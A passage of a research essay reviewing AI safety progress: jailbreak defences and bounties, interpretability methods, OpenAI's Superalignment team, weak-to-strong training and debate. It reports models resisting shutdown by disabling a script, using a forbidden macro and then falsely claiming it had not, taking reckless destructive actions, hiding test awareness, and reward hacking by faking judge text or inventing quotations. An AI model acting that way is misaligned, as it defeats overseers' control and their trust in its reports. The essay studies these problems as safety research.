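For a funder, a curve like this is more direct evidence than expert opinion because it shows how much reaching the goal would cost. The funder can pay if the cost is affordable, but if it is absurdly high, only a better method will help, since the curve describes what existing methods do with more resources. Robustness has the measured curve that the curve test requires, but the curve is too flat for money to be enough.

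The price is very uncertain, because the projection extends up to a billion times beyond the largest training run and all the models belong to one family of networks. But even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, human-level robustness on this one small test would still cost more than a billion dollars.

Part of the limit on scores comes from the test itself. Three members of the team, along with GPT-4, tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best model. They judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object, and some now looked like a different one. With those images removed, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the estimated human score rises from about 90% to 96%. Three people from one team are a small sample, but the result suggests that the field spent years aiming for a score that nobody could fully reach.

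### Why so many defences failed

The record leaves out most of what researchers published. RobustBench lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracy below 2%, including one at zero. A later defence scored 75.28% on the standard test, enough to rank first, but fell to 73.10% when testers adapted the attack to it.

Carlini has written many papers showing that other people's defences do not work. One of these defences had appeared at a leading computer security conference. Its developers' own attack made the classifier more accurate than it was on ordinary images, which they should have recognised as a sign that the attack was flawed. Carlini changed one character in the test code, and accuracy fell from 92% to 5%.

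Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers tended to chase target scores without rigorous, standard tests, and so produced improvised defences that seemed effective until somebody else evaluated them. The people who propose a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, and have little reason to keep looking for stronger attacks once the results are good enough to publish.

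These failures are striking because it was easy to check whether a defence worked. Carlini could test a defence for images within two days, since the mathematics used to train a classifier also helps to find its mistakes. The case partly supports Yudkowsky. Researchers published a great deal of bad work, as he would expect, but easy checks let a few sceptics identify it using a shared benchmark.

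Carlini counts more than 9,000 papers on robustness to hostile inputs in ten years. If each took half a person-year, which is only a guess, that would be 4,500 person-years, about as much work as has gone into the P versus NP problem.

Language models may be harder still. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that researchers made slow progress even on toy problems, and that the new problems are less well defined. An image has a correct label, but nobody has a formula for whether an answer would help someone build a bomb. Carlini, a co-author, accepts that text might be easier to defend because an attacker can make fewer changes to it, but worries more that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had worked.

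### Classifiers around a language model

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Anthropic made the problem more manageable by aiming for less than full robustness. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, strategies that each reliably get detailed answers to nearly all questions in a dangerous subject. They reasoned that a novice trying to make a chemical weapon needs many correct answers and cannot tell which ones are wrong.

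The defence adds two models to the one it protects. The first screens what the user writes, and the second checks the answer as it appears and can stop it partway through. Both learn from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which might allow high-school chemistry but forbid advice on purifying restricted chemicals. Another language model writes training examples of each kind, and the developers translate and reword them for variety. If a new threat appears, the developers can edit the list and retrain both models.

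For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same research, reports that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying and did not find one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. Anthropic then tested a cheaper version on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, while increasing refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points and running costs by 23.7%.

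The system did worse in a public trial in February 2025. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four people then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Willison (2025) had objected that the goal was too narrow, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also expose worrying gaps. The objection is fair, although partial success is less useful to the novice the designers had in mind.

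In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with one that evaluates each answer together with the question, and then reduced the computation it required. In the final design, a very simple detector monitors the protected model's internal computations during every conversation and passes about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier for a second check.

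| System | Relative running cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final design | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving is impressive, but the gain in security is less certain. Testers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final design and found one serious weakness. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected to find about four. Even if the final design were no more secure, they would have found one or none roughly 12% of the time. No jailbreak in that test got the model to answer all eight target questions in enough detail. However, experts working outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated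 tools and a lot of effort.

### Who is protected in 2026

Outside testers agree that such defences make attacks take much more work. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads this work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), compared two models released six months apart. The team broke the first in about 10 minutes and needed more than seven hours for the second. Davies credits companies' effort and investment for the improvement, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. In a large competition, differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. But the team had broken every model it tested, and in February 2026 AISI announced on its *Frontier AI Trends Report* page an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

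AI companies now differ widely in how well their models resist attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. An attacker could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack tried, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI used about 1,500 prepared attacks and deliberately left out harder ones that adjust to each refusal, so a skilled attacker might succeed for less than $14,000.

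Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the measured chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on Astra and 12 on Neon. One success is far from a universal jailbreak, and a company may ban the account before the attacker makes that many attempts.

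Developers that run a model on their own servers can also fix it. In June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government restricted access to it because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic had dealt with the problem and restored access worldwide by 1 July.

### What a narrow defence can buy

Anthropic made progress without solving adversarial examples because it had an easier task than the CIFAR-10 researchers. An image classifier has to give the right answer every time, whereas a safeguard can block doubtful requests, and a company loses little by refusing one request in 2,000. The CIFAR-10 attacker has a complete copy of the classifier and the defender cannot respond, but a company can hide its safeguards, watch for repeated attempts and update its defences. It only has to make an attack take more time and skill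 than most attackers have. A company can buy all of this one subject at a time, by paying for training examples, testers and compute.

The safeguards protect only the subjects and models that companies have invested in protecting. Davies's team needed about five hours to break one model on biological weapons, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Attackers can also choose a different company's model. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (May 2026) found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98–100% of attempts. The classifiers also don't protect a model whose weights are public or stolen.

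To build a classifier, developers must also be able to describe the forbidden content and recognise examples of it. They can do this for nerve agents, but would struggle to do it for a model that subtly sabotages research its overseers do not fully understand. Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples.

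## Interpretability: a problem declared ready for engineering

The most worrying misbehaviour is the kind that nobody could recognise from a model's answers. Interpretability researchers hope to find signs of it in the model's internal computations. They can record every number in a network, switch off any part and repeat the experiment as often as they like, none of which a neuroscientist can do with a human brain. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. In 2023 Anthropic declared that the next obstacle was mainly engineering. It was in effect publicly forecasting that progress, once limited by ideas, was now limited by money, and three years later we can check that forecast.

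### Why one neuron has many meanings

A neural network is made of simple units called neurons, each of which outputs a number, its activation. Finding out what each neuron responds to isn't enough to understand a network, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives two examples. One neuron in a small language model was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an image model, a single neuron responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

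The leading explanation is superposition. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Researchers call these patterns features. Each feature is a direction in a space with one dimension per neuron. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. Features in these directions interfere with each other only slightly, provided few are active at once.

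A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the features from another model's activations. Its first layer, the encoder, assigns a strength to each of a very large number of possible features, most of which get zero. Its second layer, the decoder, adds the features together in proportion to their strengths to reconstruct the original activations. Training minimises the average of

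*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*‖*dᵢ*‖

where *x* is the list of activations, *x̂* the reconstruction, *fᵢ* the strength of feature *i* and *dᵢ* its direction. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the use of many or strong features, and *λ* sets how heavily.

Suppose a model has two neurons, whose activations are 3 and 4, and the autoencoder has three features: A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). A at strength 3 plus B at strength 4 reproduces the activations exactly, and so does C alone at strength 5. If *λ* is 1, the first solution has a loss of 7 and the second a loss of 5, so training favours C. Lowering C to 4.5 reduces the loss further, to 4.75, because the penalty falls by 0.5 while the error rises by only 0.25.

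The example also shows two weaknesses of the method. The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong the features are. More seriously, the autoencoder selected C because C was the simplest explanation, but the two activations don't show whether the model was using one concept or two.

### From a toy model to a commercial one

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a tiny one-layer language model, splitting 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A human judge found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons, without knowing which were which. Anthropic wrote that, for the first time, it felt the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

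About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models (*Scaling Monosemanticity*, 2024). They trained autoencoders of three sizes on activations from the model's middle layer.

| Features | Dead features (never active in a sample of 10 million words or word pieces) | Working features, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
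| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

Many of the features were abstract. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in photographs as well as text, although the autoencoder had seen only text during training. The researchers could also change what Claude did by forcing a feature to be active. When they raised a feature for scam emails to ten times its usual maximum, Claude wrote a scam email it would normally refuse to write.

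The engineering forecast had passed its first test: the method worked on a large model, and the training loss fell smoothly as compute increased. The paper does not give the model's size and omits units from some graphs, so it is hard for outsiders to estimate what the work cost.

Within a year of the forecast, the same team was asking for new science. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations, but only in one layer, and Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding the rest in every layer by the same method would have taken much more compute than training Claude, so they called for far more efficient algorithms. They also described a "very fundamental" problem with features that are spread across several layers, and did not know how to solve it.

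Researchers could also follow the smooth curve to a lower loss without knowing whether they understood the model any better. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the loss was only a proxy for interpretability and that they had no ground truth to compare their features with. Feature names can mislead too. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that researchers named the bridge feature after the texts that activated it most strongly, but that the text is unrelated to the bridge most of the time the feature is active.

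### Google DeepMind's comparison with a simpler method

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind worked on sparse autoencoders for much of 2024. In 2025 the team examined whether the method could do anything useful that simpler methods could not. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests from a model's activations. They trained their detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different collections, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as those that asked the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

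The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. It learns the weights from labelled examples and needs very little compute. The simple detector in Anthropic's latest jailbreak defence works similarly.

The probe scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A score of 1 would mean it ranked every harmful prompt above every harmless one, and random guessing would score 0.5. No single autoencoder feature could fit the training examples well. About 20 features together fit them well but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected a detector built from a few meaningful features to ignore accidental patterns in the training data.

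Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. When the team then gave a linear probe the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05. The autoencoder had evidently lost some of the information the probe needed.

The autoencoders did help by revealing that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, so a detector could have separated the two groups by looking for question marks. The team corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could expose such flaws about as well. They recalled in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that promising results had fooled them at first, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared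 whenever they tried hard to find a strong rival method.

Smith and colleagues gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field had invested too much in them, though they did not call the method useless. A model may not represent harmful intent as a single concept, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would have no feature for it. Still, other teams had reported similarly disappointing results when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove dangerous knowledge from them.

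Researchers can test whether sparse autoencoders find the right features by running them on artificial data built from known features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features. Real activations may differ from artificial ones, but this is a bad result for a method meant to find the features.

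### Practical tools or complete understanding

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted the field to spend more. In an April 2025 essay, he estimated that interpretability could become a reliable way to diagnose models within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive sooner. He set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027. The argument for more money is strong if researchers can do much of the remaining work in parallel, but weaker if they first need a better method.

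In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues at DeepMind announced in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that they had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They now judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the final goal. They regretted measuring their 2024 progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, because it was unclear what a somewhat lower error would let anyone do.

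They also recommend trying easy methods first. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems, even when its instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and did not need to examine its activations. The reasoning suggested that the model was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied.

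The strongest case for practical interpretability comes from Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represented being tested, and when they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%. Unlike repeated testing, this helps to distinguish a model that behaves well in general from one that does so only when it recognises a test. The correction was only partial, and altering activations may affect the model's behaviour in other ways. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simpler technique.

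A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* objected that nobody can predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have justified their theories by what they would achieve within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods now have to compete with methods that do not try to explain anything, so the work that scores well survives, and it may not be the work that produces understanding.

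Nanda and colleagues accept part of this. They think some researchers should follow their curiosity, though they disagree among themselves about how many. They would also welcome a complicated method, such as one based on singular learning theory, if it demonstrably worked. But they expect too many researchers to choose beautiful problems over useful ones. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, and Nanda now thinks its most ambitious vision is probably dead. The practical branch is still small, and *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) put it at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff.

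The choice between linear probes and autoencoders depends largely on whether people can name the danger beforehand. A linear probe is accurate and takes little compute, but it can only look for something that somebody has already thought of and collected examples of. An autoencoder needs no labels, so it can find concepts that nobody expected. Nanda and colleagues still consider autoencoders powerful for finding such concepts, and this is their most important use if a model might have goals its developers did not anticipate.

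### Turning activations into sentences

Sparse autoencoders produce long lists of features that someone must then interpret. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that produces ordinary sentences instead, and the technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), describes how it works. One copy of the model under study receives the activations from a single point in a text and describes them in words. A second, shortened copy tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

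Subhash Kantamneni, who had hoped that sparse autoencoders would win the 2025 comparisons, helped develop the new method. Another researcher independently developed a very similar one at about the same time.

Anthropic used it to assess Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user well before the model began its reply, which led the team to look for faulty training examples. They found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

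During its assessment, a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used a macro (a kind of shortcut) in a programming task whose instructions prohibited them. It also added a line to its program stating that it had not used one. The method's descriptions of the model's activations at that point referred to misleading a grader, which the model's written output never mentioned.

The method can also detect when a model recognizes a test without saying so. The team sampled 50 points from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response if the method's description of any point referred to being tested. This happened in more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 4% in ordinary programming sessions. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same. They use the measure only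 for comparisons because it clearly misses cases. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the measure identified fewer responses than the researchers found by counting those in which the model mentioned a test in writing.

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a famous source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs at several nearby points. They can check claims about the text but not claims about the model's thinking, so they confirm important findings by other means.

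More training compute evidently improves the reconstructions without making the descriptions more truthful. Reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variation in activations at the start of the main training and 60–80% at the end, rising by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubles. The descriptions also become more informative, though sometimes only slightly, and on one test the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. But the writing gets worse, and the rate of false claims about the text hardly changes.

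The researchers also compared the two kinds of autoencoder on a realistic task, in which AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's developers had secretly trained it to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Agents with the new method could identify the cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help in any version of the test. But when the agents could search the documents from the first stage of the model's training, the search alone worked well and the new method added nothing.

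### How the forecast turned out

Anthropic now routinely examines its models' activations before release, and still uses sparse autoencoders to do so. *White-Box Interpretability* describes one that the company trained on Mythos Preview, with features for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion, and guilt over wrongdoing. In its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its activations represented these actions as transgressive as it took them. That month, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included new work on sparse autoencoders, which the company has found useful enough to keep improving even though they did worse in DeepMind's comparison.

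Interpretability tools that work on one model do not always work on another. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on an open model, states that its developers do not claim to understand the model's internal behaviour. Probes for detecting invented facts had worked on one of Meta's Llama models but at first failed on this one, because its activations grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. Engineers can fix such a fault once they notice it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, finds it still unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the dangerous failures that ordinary testing misses.

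Anthropic's forecast was right about the next step. Engineering took sparse autoencoders from a toy model to a commercial one in eight months, and money has since paid for larger autoencoders and their regular use before models are released. It also pays for the new method, which requires training two large models for each one that researchers want to study. But scale did not produce a complete account of any large model, or a way to check whether one would be correct. The most useful advance of 2026, using sentences instead of a list of features, was a new idea that took a lot of compute to carry out.

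The forecast may also have helped draw too many people to one method. One researcher credited *Towards Monosemanticity* with much of the influence that sparse autoencoders had on the field, including on the researcher's own work. Many teams then competed to lower the autoencoders' reconstruction error, as others had competed to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Once the first large autoencoders existed, a funder could have asked for an inexpensive comparison with linear probes before paying for larger autoencoders.

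## OpenAI's Superalignment team and the problem of supervising stronger systems

Interpretability researchers look for faults inside a model, while researchers in scalable oversight try to improve the judgement of whoever checks its answers. That judgement matters because developers use it to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then trains the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

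This method rewards approval, which reflects quality only when people can judge the answer. If a model writes a million lines of code, no human rater can tell whether all of it does what the user wanted. A rater who cannot distinguish a correct answer from a convincing one rewards both, and convincing answers may be easier for the model to learn to produce than correct ones. When a model learns to exploit errors in its reward, researchers call it reward hacking.

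### A promise of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to solve this problem within four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured to date. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check that it was aligned, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. The plan would have turned a problem limited by ideas into one limited by money, because once people had worked out how to supervise one automated researcher, more compute would let it do the rest of the research.

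That December OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, started *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a $10 million programme. It offered $100,000 to $2 million to laboratories, nonprofits and individuals. Graduate students could receive $150,000, half of it for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment. One of the resulting papers was *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), which acknowledges a grant.

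The team lasted ten months. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn (2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*) that it never received anything close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Nobody had defined how to count the 20%, so it could have meant 5% a year for four years or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

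Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI moved the remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Goldman (2024) cited a Bloomberg report that the company would fold the team into its broader research. By August, three of the people who wrote the team's main paper had also left, according to Fortune (2024).

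OpenAI never ran the experiment it had announced, so this history does not show that alignment mainly needs more compute, or that even a rich company could not buy progress. One of Kahn's sources said that the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas. This suggests that the team had experiments waiting, but not that they would have worked, and people who lose a budget dispute tend to believe that the money mattered. The episode is better evidence about how reliable such promises are. Several sources thought that the team lost its only influential advocate when Sutskever fell out with Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, though another said the trouble had started earlier. Either way, the compute depended on the company's internal politics, which a larger research grant from outside would not have changed.

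### Weak-to-strong generalization

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a system far smarter than themselves, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), the team's main paper, used a weak model in place of the people. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. If the large model merely copied its supervisor, it would do no better. But it may already have the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, in which case the labels only have to show it which task the developers want it to do.

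The paper measures success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the large model's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 50%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

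| Task | PGR with simple training | Most successful change |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors; often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers; up from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors; sometimes over 40% when the gap was small | Using a chain of models, each supervising a slightly larger one |
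| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%; almost never over 20% | Training the student on the conversations first, without the ratings; about 10–20 points higher |

The students did worst at predicting people's preferences, the task developers rely on when they train chatbots from human feedback. None of the changes worked on every task. The chain of models, for example, helped little with language questions and not at all with preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that solving the problem would take "qualitatively new techniques".

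The Superalignment team also warned that its experiment might be easier than the real problem in two ways. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more readily than GPT-4 copied a small model's errors. GPT-4 had also probably read human answers to similar questions during its training. A future model could not learn superhuman answers this way, because nobody has written them down.

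When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved early in training and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. The researchers could tell when to stop training because they had the correct answers, but someone supervising a superhuman system would not have them.

Later work has improved on these results where people can check the answers. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a small network on the weak model's internal activations to predict which of that model's labels are correct, and discards the rest. Student models trained on the remaining labels did about as well as those trained on correct answers in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. But to train such a network, somebody presumably has to know which labels are correct.

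Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found a possible warning sign of memorisation that can be checked without correct answers. Models whose training reward quickly reached its maximum had mostly memorised, while those whose reward rose slowly tended to learn something general. Experiments like these are quick to run and easy to score, and researchers have set AI agents to work on them.

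### Debate before a weaker judge

Weak-to-strong training depends on the student making good use of poor labels. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, is an attempt to get better labels. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, a weaker judge (a person or another model) picks the winner, and training rewards the model that wins. Debate works if it is easier to expose a false claim than to defend one.

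The judge needs to check only a small part of the argument. Suppose one model writes a large program and the other claims that it contains a bug. They can narrow the dispute to one function, then to one line, and finally to a simple fact, such as which version of a software library is installed. If an argument has a million steps and the debaters halve the disputed part each round, they reach a single step in 20 rounds. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved a similar result about the judge's workload. If a circuit of a million elementary operations can compute the answer, the judge needs to inspect only about 23 bits of the debate.

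The 2018 proposal included a proof that a judge limited to quick computations could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. Dishonest debaters could gain an advantage by being evasive or using ambiguous words, so the researchers changed the rules. One rule, meant for AI debaters, saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which cannot adjust its meaning to fit the later argument because it does not know how the argument has developed.

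They found no rule to stop what they called obfuscated arguments. An example is a debate about a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but would have to factor the number to say which, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

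Judges cannot easily distinguish this from the opposite case, in which an honest debater gives a long, correct argument and a dishonest one insists that it contains an error. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could construct a flawed argument of this kind for every physics question they studied. They concluded that debate could verify an argument only if it was short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few. They believed many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

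Theorists later designed a protocol that avoids the problem. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) says that it keeps the debaters' work manageable and that the judge checks only a small part of the computation. But a debater must write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

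*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims. The estimator gives each claim a probability of being true, but does not have to identify which one is false. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can answer. The prover earns points in proportion to the estimator's error, but only if it named the right direction.

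Suppose the prover makes ten claims, one of which is false, but neither debater can tell which one. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only a tenth. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to a hundredth. The prover therefore gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw it cannot find.

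Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can always win if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its claims make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of the positive studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority. A proof with a hundred steps is much less stable, because one wrong step ruins it. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, which makes it less useful but does not let a dishonest prover win.

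The proof also requires the prover to make few claims at a time. The upper limit on the estimator's work grows as *q*·2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims. Going from five claims to ten multiplies the limit by about 65,000.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three researchers who later became co-authors found the mistake and corrected it in the July 2026 version. Irving, who contributed to this work at the UK AI Security Institute, is now at Resolution. Other theorists are still designing protocols, such as the one in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026).

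### Debate in practice

In early experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. The results were mixed when the judge could see everything. The debaters may have helped just by supplying evidence, which is easier than exposing bad reasoning.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as models improve. They gave models chess-style ratings, under which a player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. They then estimated how often a trusted model could successfully oversee one rated 400 points higher in general ability, using other models as intermediate overseers where that helped. The estimate was 51.7% for debate, but only 10.0% for finding malicious changes to code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt.

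In the main debate test, better models made better judges but not more persuasive debaters, which is encouraging. But in the code test, attackers gained more from general ability than inspectors did. Oversight also succeeded less often with stronger systems, and even debate would fail almost half the time at a 400-point gap.

Google DeepMind has since trained a model by debate instead of only testing finished models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. When trained without a critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions included text written to look as if it came from the judge or a critic. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising.

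In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions in front of the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers without an answer key need this stability because they may train for too long.

Debate training took more steps, and it worked only because the researchers limited the length of the criticisms. Without a limit, the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Even with the limit, the critic learned to quibble over the wording of problems, and it fooled a weaker judge by inventing quotations. The limit also prevents a critic from fully explaining a subtle error.

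Criticism helps only some judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism added nothing.

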